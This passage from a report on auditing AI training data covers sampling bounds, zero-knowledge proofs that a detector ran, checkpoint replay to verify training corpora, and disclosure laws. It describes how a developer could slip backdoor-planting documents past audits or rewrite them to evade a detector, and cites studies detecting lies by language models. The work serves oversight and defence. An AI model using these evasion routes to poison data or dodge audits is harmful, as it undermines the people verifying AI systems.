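| Is every document harmless, or is at least a share ε bad? | 30 | 30 |
| Does the mixture match a declaration? | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Does it match, tolerating a distance of ε/2? | 1.9 million | 400,000 |
| How many categories are there? | 7.2 million | 100,000 |
| Is the mixture far from even? | 100,000 | 550 |

### Why rare documents escape these proofs

The protocols are guaranteed to reject a false claim only when the corpus is ε-far from having the property, and they are useless when ε is very small. If each distinct text in Dolma 3 is a category, √k/ε² exceeds the size of the corpus once ε is below 0.4 percent, or 15 million documents.

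The first row of the table requires far fewer documents for a given ε, but the owner's help does not reduce that number. Suppose an owner has planted documents in a clean corpus and answers every question as an honest owner of the clean version would. Until the auditor reads a planted document, the exchange is the same as in an honest audit. The auditor therefore still has to read 3/ε documents for 95 percent confidence. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) cites the general result that an interactive proof of this kind needs on the order of 1/ε queries for every nontrivial property.

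Their own work concerns cases where some items matter more than others. The distance from the property is then a weighted share, and the verifier can draw items in proportion to their weights. The weights could reflect how much harm each document does, but an auditor could sample by those weights only if someone had already found the harmful documents.

### Proving that a detector ran on every document

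The 1/ε bound applies to an auditor who learns about documents only by reading them. The root of a hash tree depends on every document, so a cryptographic proof about the root can cover the whole corpus without the auditor reading any documents.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that produces such proofs. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the corpus, and the auditor then names a program, such as a detector. The owner runs it on the committed data and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that lets anyone verify that the program ran correctly without learning anything else about the documents. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second.

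Producing the proof is the expensive part. In one test, researchers spent $108, or about 10 cents per image, to prove that each of 1,020 flower photographs was dissimilar to a copyright holder's image. At that price, a proof for 3.87 billion items would cost about $400 million. But the price depends heavily on the program. A check of 14,979 random items with a small film-recommendation model cost $10.59, or 0.07 cents per item. At that price, 3.87 billion items would cost $2.7 million.

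Proofs are still too slow for a detector based on a large language model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews the existing systems. The fastest it lists takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one input. At 15 minutes per document, one machine would need 110,000 years for Dolma 3.

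They propose running the detector on only a random sample of the committed documents, and proving that it ran on them. They would then bound the share of flagged documents with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 15,000 documents for a margin of one percentage point at 95 percent confidence. Unlike with an ordinary sample, the auditor doesn't have to see the documents. The result is again a bound on prevalence, so the sample can still miss rare documents.

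Even a proof that covers every document certifies only what the detector flagged, including its errors. A detector with a specificity of 99.9 percent would wrongly flag 3.9 million documents in a clean corpus the size of Dolma 3. The auditor can check for such errors by asking the owner to open random samples of the flagged and unflagged documents. This is the two-stage design of scoring every document and then sampling, and it has the same weakness with rare documents, but the auditor no longer has to trust the owner's scores.

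The auditor should also keep the detector secret until the owner has committed to the corpus. Otherwise the owner can rewrite bad documents until the detector passes them. An outside attacker may still find wording that the detector misses. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list data poisoning as an attack that ZkAudit does not protect against.

Hardware attestation avoids the extra computation these proofs require. A secure chip signs a statement about which program it ran, and the auditor checks the signature. In principle, such a chip could run a large detector on every committed document at nearly normal speed, but the auditor has to trust the chip and its maker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a problem for agreements between countries. They also object that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop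 and install. They accept attested network cards as a stopgap because these work in existing data centres, but consider them more vulnerable to tampered firmware and supply chains.

### Did the committed corpus train the model?

These proofs concern only the corpus the owner committed to, and the owner may have trained the model on a different one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed an early way to check. The developer gives a trusted verifier the corpus, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer must also calculate the random seed for training from the hashes of all the documents.

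The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing a single bit of one document changes the order completely. A developer who trained on one corpus would therefore find it very hard to construct another that, in its own prescribed order, would have led to the same checkpoints.

The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the documents that should have come just before it. Models predict text better if they have just trained on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues could see the pattern by testing 1 percent of the data, which took 1.3 percent of the computing used for training. The test also exposes padding, because the model has no such advantage on documents it never saw.

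Undisclosed additions are harder to find, since the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. It can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next using only the declared documents, and compare the result with the developer's checkpoint. The two never match exactly because of rounding differences in the hardware, so an addition can be detected only if it changes the result by more than this noise. In the experiments, the checkpoints were about 490 million tokens apart, and the comparison revealed an addition of 5 percent, or about 25 million tokens, from a different source.

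In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens were enough to create a simple backdoor. The addition that Choi and colleagues detected was 60 times as large, and their model processed more than 420,000 tokens in each of its 18,000 training steps. Choi and colleagues state that their method does not catch small additions, so it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations.

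Exact replay, which Donaghy and colleagues made possible for their model, removes the noise. An auditor could then detect one extra document, but only by replaying the step in which the developer used it. The formula for planted documents also applies here, with steps in place of documents. If a developer slips 250 documents into 250 different steps, an auditor who replays 1.19 percent of the run has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If all 250 are in one step, the auditor has to replay 95 percent of the run for the same chance. These figures don't show whether a model would retain a backdoor that it learned in a single step.

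More recent proposals combine replay with commitments. In *OVIG*, the developer publishes the rules of the run and the hash-tree roots of the dataset and starting model before training. A committee can then work out which documents belong in each batch and prepare to replay parts of the training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to do this without showing the auditor any data. In their design, the developer commits to the corpus, the starting parameters and the model's architecture, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. The auditor installs a device that records the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent a training run. The auditor later picks training steps and randomly selects numbers within them, and the developer proves that those numbers are correct.

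If 1 percent of the numbers in a step are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every error. This sample size comes from the formula used for document sampling, ln(1/δ)/ε, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻²⁰. An undisclosed document would probably change most of the numbers in its step, so the check should be very sensitive in the steps the auditor picks. It provides no direct evidence about the other steps.

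Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. The riskiest of the thirteen open problems they list is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation by which a model learns from its errors) for a model with at least a million parameters. If that proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

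### What the law requires and what auditors need

Disclosure laws require much less than these methods would provide. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets. The description must cover, among other things, the data's sources, the approximate number of items, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Neither law, as passed, requires a developer to publish a commitment or to let outside auditors draw random documents.

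Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A poisoned corpus would probably not count until it had caused serious harm.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more access, data and computing power, though they studied audits of models rather than corpora. In each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied the networks' size, the number of queries to the model, and how much of the model's internal workings the networks had access to.

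When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This measure of unequal treatment is a difference between two averages, so the auditor mainly needs a larger sample, as when estimating what share of a corpus is toxic.

More queries did not make up for limited access when an auditor tried to catch a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Each of several further levels of access helped, but queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

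In the third task, the auditor had to recognise lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to one layer.

These scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 for familiar lies and 0.67 for new kinds. More training examples usually lowered the score for new kinds slightly, perhaps because the auditor became too specialised. A detector tuned on known poisoning attacks could fail in the same way, and a proof that it ran on every document would not reveal the failure.
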